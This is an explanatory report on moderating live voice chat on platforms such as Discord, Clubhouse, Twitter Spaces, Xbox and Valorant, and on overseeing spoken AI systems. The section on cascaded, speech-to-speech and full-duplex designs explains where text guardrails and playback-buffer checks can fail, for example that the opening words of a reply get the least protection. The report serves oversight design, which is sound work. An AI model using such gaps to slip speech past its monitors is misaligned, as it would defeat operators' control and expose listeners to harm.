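# Lessons from moderating live voice platforms for overseeing spoken AI systems

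## Why live speech is hard to oversee

Voice moderation means finding and acting on harmful speech in live conversation, such as slurs, threats, or sexual remarks aimed at children. Online games with voice chat have needed it for well over a decade, and social audio apps, where strangers talk in virtual rooms, have needed it since about 2020. Companies that run spoken AI, software that holds conversations aloud, now have a related problem, except that one of the two speakers is their own product.

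People misbehaved on shared voice lines long before online voice chat. In *Moderation Challenges in Voice-based Online Communities on Discord*, Jiang, Kiene and colleagues (2019) describe a forerunner, the telephone party line, on which several households shared one connection. AT&T issued etiquette guidelines for party lines, but callers frequently broke them. Harassment is also common in games. *The Unique Challenges of Audio Content Moderation Part One* (2021), published by ADL, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hate, cites an ADL survey in which 48 percent of American adult players had encountered harassment in voice chat.

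The volume is new, though. On an average day in early 2025, users of the games platform Roblox talked for 1.1 million hours. Listening to one day's speech would take about 137,500 people working eight-hour shifts. More than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week, according to a figure from its maker, OpenAI, cited in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch.

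### From the microphone to the sanction

If a player in a game's voice channel shouts a slur at a stranger, someone has to record the sound before anyone can act on it. Recording is a choice, because a platform's servers can pass speech along without keeping any of it. There are serious reasons not to record, and ADL lists users' privacy, the cost of storage and the effect on the people who have to listen. The law is another obstacle. Jiang and colleagues counted eleven US states, along with countries such as Germany and Turkey, where everyone in a conversation must consent before anyone records it.

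Without a recording, moderators can prove little about what was said in a voice channel. Jiang and colleagues learned this from 25 volunteer moderators on Discord, a chat service that at the time offered no way to record its voice channels. A moderator could join the channel and hope that the abuse was still going on, or could question witnesses afterwards. "Unless you actually heard it yourself, there's no way to know," one of them said of spoken violations. One team banned a user after a single complaint, but another moderator warned that some members file false reports to hurt people they dislike.

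Storing the audio solves part of this, but the platform then has to decide how long to keep it. One compromise is a rolling buffer, a short recording that constantly overwrites itself unless something, such as a user's report, triggers a save. Moderators also need to know who was talking, and they often can't tell from sound alone because no moderator knows every voice in a community of tens of thousands. Some of the Discord moderators therefore asked for screen recordings, since Discord draws a green circle around the picture of whoever is speaking. Even those didn't help much when several people shouted at once.

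The next step is transcription, in which speech-recognition software, or a speaking AI model itself, produces a text version of what someone said. ADL's *The Unique Challenges of Audio Content Moderation Part Two* (2021) describes how software at the time usually transcribed the audio and then ran the transcript through filters built for text, which were more advanced than anything built for sound. Transcription removes volume, pitch and much of the sense of who talked over whom. Recognition software also makes more mistakes with dialects missing from its training data.

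These errors compound because the filter checks only the software's transcript. If the software transcribes nine in ten slurs correctly and the filter catches nine in ten of those, together they catch about eight in ten. An audio classifier is a model that can get around transcription errors by scoring the sound itself for violations, with or without text.

A human reviewer may then check what the software flags, mainly to supply context. The Discord moderators told interviewers that the same word could be a greeting between friends or an expression of hatred. Some banned it regardless of context, and others judged case by case.

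The last step in moderation is the sanction. A moderator on a text forum can delete a post without punishing its author, but live speech can't be deleted. Jiang and colleagues point out that the only way to stop the content is to stop the person, so moderators warn, mute, suspend or ban the speaker. These sanctions are harsher than deleting a post and rest on weaker evidence, which speakers also need if they want to appeal.

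### Text can wait

A text message is complete before anyone except its author sees it. The platform's server receives it first and can check it before the recipient knows it exists. Twitch, the live-streaming site, gives broadcasters a tool called AutoMod that holds risky chat messages for a moderator to approve or deny. Roblox blocks offending text automatically, within milliseconds.

Recorded audio can also be processed before it is published. *Harmonizing the Cacophony with MIC* (2021) contrasts Spotify, which does this with uploaded audio, with a Discord voice channel, where oversight requires either a moderator in the channel or a recording. Voice channels are therefore hard to oversee because the conversation is live, not because it is audio.

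Listeners hear each word of live speech almost as soon as it is spoken, so there is no finished message to inspect first. A platform could delay everyone's voice by a few seconds, but nobody could converse that way. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) cites a measurement across ten languages that puts the average response time in conversation at 230 milliseconds, and another that puts overlapping speech at 10 to 20 percent of spoken time. If a platform delayed each side by two seconds, a person who asked a question would wait more than four seconds for the first word of the answer.

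Platforms therefore deliver speech immediately and check it afterwards. Detection latency is the time between someone speaking harmful words and the system flagging them. Exposure is harmful speech that a listener has already heard, regardless of what anyone does later.

If a voice classifier takes 15 seconds to flag a slur, the limit Roblox gave for its own in 2025, a person speaking at 150 words a minute will have said about 37 more words by then. Strangers on the telephone often talk faster, at around 190 words a minute, which raises the figure to about 48. Cutting the delay to five seconds would reduce it to about a dozen words at the slower rate, but the target would still hear the slur immediately. With human speakers, a faster system therefore mostly prevents repeat offences.

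### Who goes looking, and how often they are right

Reactive moderation means acting only after a user files a report, while proactive moderation means scanning speech for violations without waiting for one. The Discord moderators of 2019 worked reactively because they had no tool that could scan voice. Proactive scanning was already routine for text. ADL quotes Facebook's announcement that its systems found 97.1 percent of the hate speech it removed in the last quarter of 2020 before any user reported it.

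That number is a share of what Facebook removed, so it excludes posts that nobody noticed. It is easy to misread as the share of hate speech that Facebook caught.

Recall is the share of real violations that a system flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags by mistake. When violations are rare, a system can have a low false-positive rate and still have very low precision.

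If 100 of 10,000 speech clips contain a violation, a classifier with 80 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag 80 of those clips and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be 80 out of 179, or about 45 percent, so more than half of the clips sent to reviewers would be harmless.

If violations are a hundred times rarer, at 100 in a million clips, the same classifier still flags 80 violations but also flags 9,999 harmless clips, so its precision falls below 1 percent. This rate is plausible, since Roblox detected violations in as little as 0.01 percent of what its users produced between February and December 2024. However, that figure combines voice with text and images, and the rate for voice alone may be quite different.

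If a company publishes only a low false-positive rate, readers learn little about how much work its reviewers face or how many of its warnings are deserved. Recall is even harder to measure because someone has to find the violations the system missed, usually by labelling a large sample by hand.

### Three ways to build a machine that talks

The same measures apply when the speaker is an AI. The usual safeguard is a guardrail, a separate check on what a user says or what an AI answers that can block or interrupt it. Many guardrails read text, so they depend on where and when text exists in the system.

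A cascaded voice system produces text for both the user's speech and its own. Speech-recognition software transcribes the user, a text model writes a reply, and speech-synthesis software converts the reply to audio. A guardrail can check complete sentences after transcription or before synthesis, in either case before the system speaks. However, this design adds delay and loses nuance. In 2024, Défossez and colleagues put the typical delay at several seconds. Uberti and Malkani, two OpenAI engineers, add in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026) that the cascade ignored tone and pacing.

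A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, so text is a by-product. OpenAI's models of this type supply a transcript of their own replies along with the audio, but a separate recognition model transcribes the user's words. OpenAI warns in its developer reference that this second transcript can arrive before or after the reply begins and may differ from the speaking model's interpretation. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, written for developers, recommends treating it as a rough guide. A guardrail that checks the user's transcript can therefore approve a sentence that the speaking model interpreted differently.

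Many speech-to-speech models still take turns. A small detector decides when the user has finished, and the large model starts only then. A full-duplex speech-to-speech model instead listens and speaks at the same time. Moshi, which the research lab Kyutai released in 2024, was the first to do this in real time. It works in steps of 80 milliseconds and predicts each word as text just before it produces the sound. Défossez and colleagues added the text prediction because it improved the speech, but it also produces a running transcript of everything Moshi says. They provided no transcript of the user's speech, arguing that transcribing it in real time would be hard and that an outside speech recogniser would defeat the purpose of the design.

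Later full-duplex models have filled that gap. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) says the model natively provides transcripts of the user and text of its response. However, this text is less settled than it would be in a cascade because both parties may be talking at once. In the system Uberti and Malkani describe, the newest message stays provisional, and both its wording and the speaker it is attributed to can change as more speech arrives. Checking the provisional version will sometimes mean judging the wrong words, while waiting for the final version makes the check late.

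The names for these designs are imprecise. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found that builders use "full-duplex" for systems with substantially different capabilities, including pipelines in which a separate controller stops the speech when the user interrupts. Yang, Fujita and Sudo (2026), in *DuplexCascade*, built a full-duplex system from an ordinary cascade by splitting the conversation into very short "micro-turns". For oversight, a product's label matters less than which text a check can read and how early.

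### The playback buffer

According to OpenAI's developer reference, the server produces audio "faster than realtime", so during a long reply the model has usually generated some speech that the user has not yet heard. This unheard speech is the playback buffer. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime conversations* explains that on some types of connection the server manages this buffer, tracks how much has played, and discards the rest when the user interrupts.

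A guardrail can use the same opening. In OpenAI's documented setup, output checks run by default after every 100 characters of transcript and once more at the end. Text usually takes longer to speak than to generate, so the check can often cut off a reply before the bad part plays. It is less clear how long the queue of unplayed audio gets. In a 2024 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a developer complained of transcripts that ran 5 to 10 seconds past the point where the user had interrupted. This is one person's observation of an early version, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

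The buffer helps only when a harmful phrase comes late enough in the reply for the check to finish before the phrase plays. As an example, assume that the model generates speech at four times playback speed, playback starts at once, and each check takes one second. Each batch of text is 100 characters, which is about 17 words or seven seconds of speech. A harmful phrase eight seconds into the reply falls in the second batch, which is ready at 3.5 seconds and flagged at 4.5, before the phrase plays. A phrase one second into the reply falls in the first batch, which is ready at 1.75 seconds and flagged at 2.75, after the user has heard the phrase.

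The opening of a reply gets the least protection. An operator can protect it better by checking the reply in smaller batches, or by holding back the first words until a check clears them. The operator can also check the user's request before the model answers. OpenAI describes a setting that stops automatic replies so that this check can run first, which adds a little latency. An extra second's wait for a machine's answer would at worst annoy the user, but the same delay would wreck a conversation between two people because it would hold up every remark in both directions.

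Full-duplex models probably leave the operator less unheard speech to check. What such a model should say next depends on what the user is doing right now, so it can't usefully generate speech far ahead. Uberti and Malkani describe minimising buffering throughout their system, because any delay can become an audible pause. The operator can still intervene. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that interrupt a reply or end the call.

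Cutting off speech also leaves the record incomplete. OpenAI notes that its model cannot precisely align transcripts with audio, so when an interruption cuts a reply short, no transcript of the shortened version remains. An investigator who wants to know exactly what the user heard will need the audio or a separate log.

Flagging harm quickly doesn't help with an appeal if the audio is gone. Keeping all the audio also does little good if nobody has time to listen to it. Any comparison between a game's voice channel and a spoken AI system therefore has to consider four things separately: how quickly a person or system detected the harm, who reported it, what evidence survived, and who reviewed it.

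## Clubhouse, Discord and Twitter Spaces: recording and reporting in social audio apps

Clubhouse reached the public in September 2020 as an invitation-only iPhone app for live conversation. Users could open a virtual room where a few people spoke and the rest listened. Clubhouse grew from 600,000 users in December 2020 to more than 10 million the following April, according to ADL, and larger companies hurried to copy it. Telegram added group voice chats, and Twitter began testing a similar feature called Spaces.

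By the spring of 2021, Clubhouse was recording its rooms but deleting each recording when the room closed, unless someone in the room had reported a problem. Twitter kept Spaces audio for 30 days. Discord, which had offered voice chat for years, did not record it.

### Three rules about evidence

Clubhouse started without any way to report abuse, and users began complaining of antisemitic harassment there in September 2020. After a week of heated conversations about race and religion led to "a number of serious incident reports", Clubhouse told users that it had recently added blocking, muting and in-room reporting. The ordinary users who moderated each room could now also end the conversation by pressing a button.

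An in-room report alerted Clubhouse's staff and saved the evidence. The Internet Patrol quoted the guidelines of the time, under which such a report "prompts us to retain the temporary, encrypted audio recording" for an investigation. If a complaint arrived by another route, staff had no recording to review. The encryption presumably protected the audio only from outsiders, since staff listened to the recordings they kept.

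This worked much like a rolling buffer, except that the audio had to be saved before the room closed rather than within a fixed number of minutes.

Discord wrote in its privacy policy, "We generally do not store the contents of video or voice calls or channels" (quoted in Snopes, 2023). Its volunteer moderators therefore had to listen in or question witnesses, as Jiang and colleagues had found in 2019.

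Twitter kept its own recordings of Spaces for 30 days, whether or not anyone had complained. If a complaint arrived in that time, Twitter extended the period to 90 days to allow for an appeal. Twitter later let hosts make their own recordings. Adgully's *Twitter rolls out the first iteration of Spaces Recording* reported that when a host deleted a recording, Twitter still kept a file for 30 to 120 days to check it for abuse.

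### One remark under each rule

On the weekend of April 17 and 18, 2021, ADL received reports of several antisemitic incidents on Clubhouse. In one, a speaker told someone that they couldn't even prove the Holocaust had happened. To compare the three rules, suppose a speaker made this remark at 9:10 p.m. in a room that closed at 10:00.

Clubhouse would have kept the recording if a listener had reported the remark from inside the room at 9:15. A reviewer could then have heard the exact words, the tone and the conversation that led up to them. This context matters because people also repeat a denier's claims to rebut them, and a complaint may not make clear whether the speaker was endorsing the claims or rebutting them.

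Suppose that the target left the room at 9:12, nobody else complained, and the target wrote to Clubhouse the next morning. By then the recording would no longer exist. Clubhouse's staff could read the complaint and perhaps ask other people who had been in the room. Clubhouse warned users in *How to Report a Trust & Safety Violation* that without an in-app report it might not have the audio and "cannot always verify the report".

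On Discord, even a complaint made at 9:15 would have come too late to recover the remark. A volunteer who joined the channel promptly might have heard the speaker say something similar, but by breakfast the only evidence left was what witnesses remembered. Witnesses could also mislead. Jiang and colleagues described "voice raiding", in which a group joins a channel together to disrupt it, so most of the people who heard the abuse may have taken part in it.

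Twitter's staff could have listened to the remark the next morning or four weeks later. If the speaker appealed a suspension, a second reviewer could have listened to the same recording. Clubhouse made no provision for keeping recordings for appeals. SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group, quoted Clubhouse's promise to delete the audio "when the investigation is complete" and objected that the company would act as investigator, judge and enforcer, then destroy the evidence.

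The table sets out what a moderator could have relied on under the rules of spring 2021.

| Situation | Clubhouse | Discord | Twitter Spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report from inside the room, minutes later | Recording | Witnesses, and anything a moderator hears after joining | Recording |
| First report the next morning | Witnesses | Witnesses | Recording |
| First report six weeks later | Witnesses | Witnesses | Witnesses |
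| Appeal two months after a prompt report | No recording once the investigation has ended | Witnesses | Recording |

None of these rules made detection faster. All three services waited for someone to complain, so the same remark could go unnoticed on any of them.

### ADL's objection to reporting at once

ADL objected that Clubhouse's rule put the burden on the target or a witness to file a report during the conversation, when they "may be in distress or still processing the impact of the incident". ADL called Twitter's rule "more equitable" because it gave people from frequently targeted groups time to come forward, without keeping the audio forever. Fortune (2021) likewise observed that if a company saves recordings only in case users complain, it leaves moderation to its users.

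The rule had another weakness, which ADL did not raise. A room's moderators could end it at any moment, and the recording was saved only if someone complained before then. A moderator who closed the room before any complaint would therefore have erased the evidence, whether they meant to hide the abuse or stop it.

Clubhouse may have applied the rule less strictly in practice. According to its *Transparency Report 2021*, its systems kept the audio if a report came while the room was live "or shortly thereafter". The company did not define "shortly". A few extra minutes would help someone who reported as the room was closing, but not someone who took until the next day to decide to report.

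The 2021 report also doesn't show how well user reporting worked. Clubhouse listed 13,784 suspensions between August and December 2021, including 3,964 for harassment and 3,366 for hate speech. It also had some automated tools for severe violations, and said it could not count how many suspensions began with those tools rather than with user reports.

According to the report, users filed 8,229 appeals against suspensions in 2021, and Clubhouse granted 1,632 of them, or 20 percent. It explained that reviewers sometimes missed "critical context". People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the error rate across all suspensions was probably lower. Even so, one successful appeal in five is a good reason to keep the recording until the time for an appeal has passed.

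By 2022 a smaller share of appeals led to a reversal. Clubhouse's *Transparency Report 2022* gives about 1,900 reversals from 26,200 appeals, or 7 percent. That total includes repeat appeals, which Clubhouse did not fully re-examine, but among appeals with a clear outcome the rate was still about 8 percent. The company did not attribute the fall to any single change. Its workload had grown to 61,025 suspensions in the year, or about 167 a day, not counting reports that staff reviewed and dismissed. The whole company had about 100 employees, plus an outside team that covered other languages and time zones.

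Clubhouse also looked for violations itself in 2022, but mostly in text. Staff searched for keywords in places such as profiles and club names, covering four areas that included hate speech and child safety. They reviewed 14,400 profiles, clubs and similar pages and acted on 38 percent. That is a high hit rate for this kind of search, but the search could catch only people who advertised what they were doing. It would miss someone with an ordinary profile who used a slur in an ordinary room.

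### The privacy case for deletion

People speak more openly when they believe that nobody is keeping a record. SoyaCincau (2021), a Malaysian technology site, defended Clubhouse's ban on recording by users on these grounds, arguing that frank conversation was much of the app's appeal. The same reasoning applies to a company's own recordings. People were also uneasy about companies listening in. In a 2019 ADL survey, only 55 percent of adult American players supported games that actively monitored voice chat, and Sony met suspicion in 2020 when it announced that PlayStation 5 players could record voice chat and send it to moderators.

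Stored audio can also end up with people the speakers never had in mind. Clubhouse received 92 requests from governments and police in 2021, including 59 from India, and 147 in 2022. Most of the 2021 requests were for information about users. These figures do not show how many requests concerned audio, but a company can't hand over a recording it has already deleted. Deletion matters most to people who discuss politics or religion in countries where doing so is dangerous.

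Deleting recordings gives speakers only limited protection. SoyaCincau pointed out that users could not confirm that Clubhouse had deleted them. Other people in a room could also make their own recordings. In February 2021 a user streamed audio from several Clubhouse rooms to an outside website, according to TechCentral. Clubhouse banned the user and added safeguards, but the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that had already raised security concerns about the app, advised users to assume that someone was recording every conversation.

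A stranger could thus invade a speaker's privacy by recording them, while a target of abuse still had no official recording to rely on. A leaked clip may prove what someone said, but it usually reaches moderators by accident, and they may not be able to tell whether it was edited.

ADL's objection and the privacy case conflict less than they seem to. ADL wanted more time for reporting, not permanent storage, and keeping recordings for two or three days after a room closed would have addressed much of its complaint. Twitter kept recordings of every speaker for 30 days, much longer than that, though nearly all of them had done nothing wrong. The right length depends on how long targets take to report abuse, and Clubhouse's transparency reports contain no figures on that.

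### How Twitter launched Spaces

Twitter had the most generous rule on evidence, but its moderation failed badly in 2021. Elizabeth Dwoskin's investigation of the failure appeared in The Washington Post that December.

Employees asked about moderation before the launch. Kayvon Beykpour, then head of consumer product, acknowledged to them that users would probably break the rules in Spaces and that Twitter had no proper plan for dealing with it, according to The Daily Beast's *Twitter Execs Reportedly Ignored Warnings About Hate Speech on ‘Spaces’*, which summarised the Post's findings. Some of those who wanted to slow down and build safety tools first were shut out of meetings, according to Engadget's *Twitter reportedly knew Spaces could be misused*. Twitter's leaders went ahead, partly to satisfy investors who wanted new products and revenue.

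Twitter Spaces therefore launched with no human moderators listening and no software that could scan live audio. Twitter could check a Space's title for suspicious keywords, but a host could get past the filter by misspelling a word. Otherwise the company waited for listeners to complain.

Listeners in the worst rooms had little reason to report them. The Post found that hundreds of people had joined live discussions led by Taliban supporters, white nationalists and anti-vaccine activists. Most had presumably come because they agreed with the host. Engadget concluded, surely correctly, that such an audience was unlikely to report anything. Twitter might still have had a recording of each discussion, but nobody had reason to play it without a complaint.

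Clubhouse argued that live audio partly corrects itself. Its 2021 report described rooms in which someone made a false medical claim and a doctor answered on the spot. Clubhouse suspended only 66 accounts for misinformation between August and December. This kind of correction requires someone in the room who disagrees and gets a chance to speak. On Spaces, the host decides who speaks, so a host who dislikes being contradicted can refuse a listener's request to speak.

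Twitter's recommendation system then made some of these harmful rooms more popular by promoting them to more users. It treated a large audience as a sign that a Space was worth joining, but had no information about what people heard there. Each promotion could bring in more listeners, which made the room look even more popular.

Dwoskin gave a similar account in a KCRW radio interview introduced by Brand (2021), saying that Twitter did little about the hate speech even after discovering it.

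Twitter's spokesperson, Viviana Wiewall, replied that the company had fixed what it regarded as a bug in its promotion of Spaces. She said that people's safety had been a priority "since the beginning" of development. She conceded that live moderation was "not something that we have available at this time", but said Twitter was "exploring avenues".

The claims about internal meetings come from employees who spoke to one newspaper, but Twitter itself confirmed that nobody was moderating the live audio. The fix Wiewall described would have solved only part of the problem. If Twitter stopped promoting a room of white nationalists, fewer people would stumble into it, but the company still wouldn't know the room existed.

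Twitter kept the audio for 30 days, so in principle it could also have transcribed the largest Spaces overnight and searched the text for violations. This would have been too late for live listeners, but it might have identified repeat hosts before their next broadcast.

### Clubhouse after the boom

Clubhouse's audience shrank once lockdowns ended. In April 2023 the company, which had about 100 employees the previous October, cut more than half of its staff (Fortune, 2023). Later that year it rebuilt the app around recorded voice messages between friends and friends of friends. Live public rooms remained, but they were no longer the main focus, according to Yurieff in *Clubhouse Is Now an Audio Messaging App*.

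The change also eased the problem of evidence. Under its February 2024 privacy policy, Clubhouse keeps recorded chats indefinitely unless someone deletes them, so a target of abuse can still point to the message a week later (Clubhouse, 2024). However, the person who made an abusive comment can delete it, and Clubhouse then keeps a copy only temporarily.

Clubhouse largely kept its old rule for live rooms. It still recorded every room, kept the audio if someone complained while the room was live, and otherwise deleted it shortly after the room ended. The 2024 policy also allowed staff to review audio proactively and generate temporary transcripts for safety checks, but this does not establish that Clubhouse routinely did so. In its August 2025 guidelines, Clubhouse (2025) still asked members to report anything that broke the rules.

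### Discord encrypts its calls

Discord's users showed in early 2023 how much they valued its promise not to store calls. In February, the company published a new privacy policy without the sentence about not storing voice and video. Users protested on Reddit, and Discord put the sentence back word for word, according to Slashdot's *Discord Promises Outraged Users It Won't Store Call Recordings*. A spokesperson told Snopes that Discord's overall position had never changed. In March, Discord clarified in *Important Policy Updates* (2023) that it "does not store or record voice or video content".

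A company can rewrite its policy, though, and the original sentence explicitly allowed for a future change. Discord has since made the promise much harder to break by encrypting calls end to end, so that only the people in a call can decode it. It began testing the encryption in August 2023, introduced the system, called DAVE, in September 2024, and finished extending it to every voice and video call, with one exception, at the beginning of March 2026.

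Discord's *Meet DAVE* explains that each speaker's device encrypts the audio with a key that the other participants also hold. Discord's server passes the encrypted audio along but never receives the key, so it can't decode the audio. Whenever someone joins or leaves, all the keys change, and a newcomer can't decode anything sent before they arrived.

During the rollout, one participant with outdated software could remove this protection from the whole call. Discord then fell back on ordinary encryption, which protects the sound on its way to the server but lets the server decode it. Since March 2026, Discord has refused to connect any app that lacks DAVE, and it is removing the code that allowed the fallback.

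Stage channels are the exception to Discord's end-to-end encryption. Discord built them for events with large audiences, such as town halls and question-and-answer sessions, and they are the part of Discord most like Clubhouse or Spaces. Discord also says it has no current plans to encrypt text messages end to end, so it continues to moderate them.

Encryption rules out most of the methods a platform might use to oversee speech in ordinary calls. Discord can't keep a recording on its servers in case someone complains, transcribe a call there, or run an audio classifier on it. Nor can it give the police the content of a past conversation. In 2019 Discord could have started recording voice channels by changing its policy. Now it would have to change the encryption system or the software on people's devices.

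Every participant's device still decodes the sound, which leaves some room for moderation. A participant can record a call and attach the clip to a complaint. Discord could in theory build this feature into its app, or run a classifier there. The company says it designed DAVE to be compatible with additional safety features. Bots can also join encrypted calls, so a community could in principle invite one to listen for abuse, if its members accepted it.

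Clips made this way would be weaker evidence than a recording held by the platform. Discord has no copy to compare them with, so it would struggle to detect an edit. The encryption doesn't prove who spoke either, because everyone in a call holds every speaker's key, and a dishonest participant could use someone else's to encrypt a fake.

### Spaces under X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, soon laid off half its staff, and later renamed it X. By May 2023 it had about 1,300 active employees, according to a CNBC figure cited by Fortune (2023). Former employees told Fortune that Spaces had always been buggy and ran on old infrastructure from Periscope, the live-video service Beykpour had founded. Even so, one Space in November 2022 drew 2.7 million people.

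X has published little about how it moderates Spaces. In one of its half-yearly transparency reports to the EU, X says it detects violations with language models, image models and "other sophisticated machine learning methods". It gives the text of a post and the images attached to it as examples of what these models examine. X does not make clear in the report whether it scans live speech.

According to the same report, X had 1,275 people moderating the whole platform, 1,117 of whom worked mainly in English. Only one moderator had professional proficiency in Polish, listed as a second language. A reviewer can skim a reported post in seconds, but has to listen to a reported conversation or search a transcript of it. An hour-long Space in Polish would therefore strain the team.

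Some of the conditions that let harmful rooms spread in 2021 remain. In a risk assessment for the EU, X (2025) acknowledges that accounts and content are eligible for recommendation until its systems flag them. X says it uses safety models to keep violations out of recommendations and that every new product now passes safety checks before release. For a live Space, the safety models' effectiveness depends on whether X can detect a violation while people are still talking.

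In October 2026, the British media regulator, Ofcom, said it was still concerned about X's handling of illegal hate and terrorist content, despite improvements in the platform's response, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The warning covered X as a whole, so it is weak evidence about Spaces.

It is also unclear whether Twitter's 30-day rule still applies. On its page for businesses, X says a host's recording now stays available until the host deletes it. The page mentions X keeping its own copy, for at least 30 days, only for older versions of the app. X's help page on Spaces for users gives no retention period for conversations the host chose not to record.

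According to the same help page, the host is mainly responsible for keeping order in the room and can mute, remove or block speakers, or report them to X. This may work well when a stranger disrupts a friendly discussion. In the rooms the Post described, the people leading the discussion were the problem, so a listener would have to complain.

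## Xbox, PlayStation and Valorant: reports backed by recorded clips

If someone on Clubhouse complained the morning after an incident, the recording had usually been deleted, and Discord made no recordings. Three games companies instead have systems that always hold some recent audio and save it as evidence when a player makes a report. Sony built this into the PlayStation 5 in 2020, and Microsoft added it to Xbox in 2023. Riot Games began recording voice chat in Valorant, its team shooting game, in July 2022, but until the following February it used the recordings only to train its software.

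### Recording before anyone complains

Players can't start recording a slur before they hear it, so the software must already be recording. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, has described in detail how it does this with a rolling buffer. While voice reporting is on, Epic's software copies everyone's audio into a 10-megabyte buffer in the device's memory, which holds about five minutes of talk. Epic receives a copy only if someone in the conversation reports it, and closing the game erases the buffer.

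Each packet of audio also carries a digital signature, which should let Epic detect altered clips. Xbox prevents players from downloading, modifying or sharing their clips.

Riot keeps the recordings itself instead of leaving them on players' devices. This gives players longer to report, but it also means Riot stores the speech of everyone who did nothing wrong. In 2021 Riot Games told players who objected that they could turn voice chat off. PlayStation 5 owners had much the same choice, since Engadget (2020) pointed out that anyone in a voice chat could clip anyone else. In Rocket League, a car-football game owned by Epic, recording stops only if every player in the party turns it off.

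### Three sets of rules

The table compares the main terms. The PlayStation rules come from PlayStation's *Details on new voice chat functionality coming to PS5* (2020) and its current support page, the Xbox rules from Xbox's launch announcement (2023), and most of the Valorant rules from a Riot Games support page.

| | PlayStation 5 | Xbox | Valorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Up to 40 seconds of audio: 20 that the player selects, plus 10 on either side | The last 60 seconds of gameplay video, with sound | Riot's recording of the match |
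| Who can save it | Anyone in the voice chat | Any player in the game | Riot records everyone, and a report extends storage |
| Time limit | Five minutes | 60 seconds to capture, then 24 hours of online time to report | 24 hours |
| Who reviews it | Sony's moderators | Xbox Safety Team | Software and human reviewers |
| Storage after a report | No period stated | No period stated | 7 days, or up to 2 years if a penalty follows |

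Riot's 2021 privacy notice allows it to evaluate everything said in a reported match, as Upcomer's *Riot Games says it can record voice comms in VALORANT* reported. Riot's documents give different limits on how long it can keep recordings that led to a penalty in Brazil. *VALORANT Voice Evaluation Update* gives seven years, while the support page gives two years for the audio and seven for the transcript.

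The two console makers' tools also cover different conversations. Sony's works on the console's own voice chats, and Sony directs players who hear abuse inside a game to that game's reporting feature, if it has one. Microsoft's works on in-game chat across thousands of games. Microsoft chose in-game chat because players are most likely to meet strangers there. At launch, only members of Xbox's testing programme in six English-speaking countries could use the tool.

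A month later, Xbox (2023) introduced a strike system. Two strikes bring a one-day suspension, and four bring a seven-day suspension. Eight strikes block the player from messaging, party chat and multiplayer games for a year. Each strike lapses after six months, and suspended players can usually still play alone.

Riot bans offenders from voice and text chat for one to 365 days, and can ban them from Valorant if they continue. Sony promises "appropriate action" on its support page but gives no scale of penalties.

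### How abuse escapes a report

All of these tools need a listener who recognises that something is wrong, but a child may not realise that an adult's friendly questions are dangerous.

Even a listener who objects may leave the reporting to somebody else. Activision, which publishes the shooting game Call of Duty, studied reporting with researchers at the California Institute of Technology. According to Windows Central's *Activision releases a Disruptive Behavior Progress Report*, they attributed under-reporting to the bystander effect, in which each member of a group waits for another to act, and found that hostility between groups led to over-reporting.

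Reporting in the middle of a match is also a nuisance, so Xbox lets players capture a clip immediately and finish the report after the game, with a reminder if they forget.

The time limits exclude more cases. Suppose a player hears a slur ten minutes into a half-hour conversation. On Xbox, the player has to capture it within a minute, though the report can wait. On PlayStation, the player has five minutes. A Valorant player can finish the match and report it that evening. Someone who takes three days to decide is too late on PlayStation and in Valorant. On Xbox, they can still report it if they captured a clip at the time and the console has been online for less than 24 hours since then. Twitter's 30-day rule would have preserved the recording in any case.

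The clip must also capture the abuse. An Xbox clip covers the previous 60 seconds, so if a player waits 50 seconds after a slur to record it, the clip includes only ten seconds of what led up to it. If the player waits 70 seconds, the clip misses the slur. A PlayStation player can search back through five minutes but still has to find the right 20 seconds. Neither clip is long enough to show half an hour of repeated small insults.

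Reviewers need to know who spoke. Sony lets players who don't know select "I'm Unsure." Xbox's video may help, because many games display the speaker's name.

### One in five, and 23 percent

Activision has a rare measure of how much abuse players leave unreported. In August 2023 it began scanning Call of Duty's voice chat with ToxMod, software made by Modulate, so it could compare what the software found with what players reported. Activision wrote in Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (January 2024) that "only 1 in 5 users reported the behavior" that its voice moderation had found.

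Activision did not make clear whether it had counted listeners or incidents. The figure excludes abuse that the software missed. Players probably report subtle abuse less often than obvious abuse, so the reporting rate for all abuse could well be lower.

Many player reports contain nothing a moderator can use. In a June 2024 case study produced with Activision, Modulate (2024) put the share of player reports with "actionable evidence" of a violation at about 23 percent in two Call of Duty games, Modern Warfare II and Warzone. The initial analysis covered English-speaking players in North America, according to the fuller text in Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation*. Some accounts attribute the figure to Call of Duty's October 2024 progress report, but it does not appear there.

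The figure therefore has a real source, but Modulate has an interest in the result because it sells automatic scanning as an improvement on player reports. Its own software, ToxMod, also judged which reports contained evidence. If ToxMod misheard a threat, a valid report of that threat would presumably have counted as useless.

Even so, 23 percent is not suspiciously low. Xbox acted on 9.6 percent of the reports it received in 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Xbox parsed 14.8B pieces of content, according to 2025 Transparency Report* (2026), although those reports covered far more than voice. Modulate's slides, hosted by the National Academies, put the actionable share at 10.8 percent for Riot and about 15 percent for harassment reports on Discord. Both figures are second-hand, and the companies may define "actionable" differently.

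If players heard abuse on 1,000 occasions and reported one in five, they would file about 200 reports. If 23 percent of those reports contained usable evidence, there would be usable evidence for about 46 occasions, or 4.6 percent. This illustrates how quickly the losses compound, but it isn't an estimate of how much abuse gets punished.

The 23 percent is a share of all reports, including those from players who were mistaken or just angry about losing, whereas Activision's one in five concerns abuse that its software had already found. Reports of real abuse are more likely than the average report to contain evidence, so 4.6 percent is probably too low in this respect.

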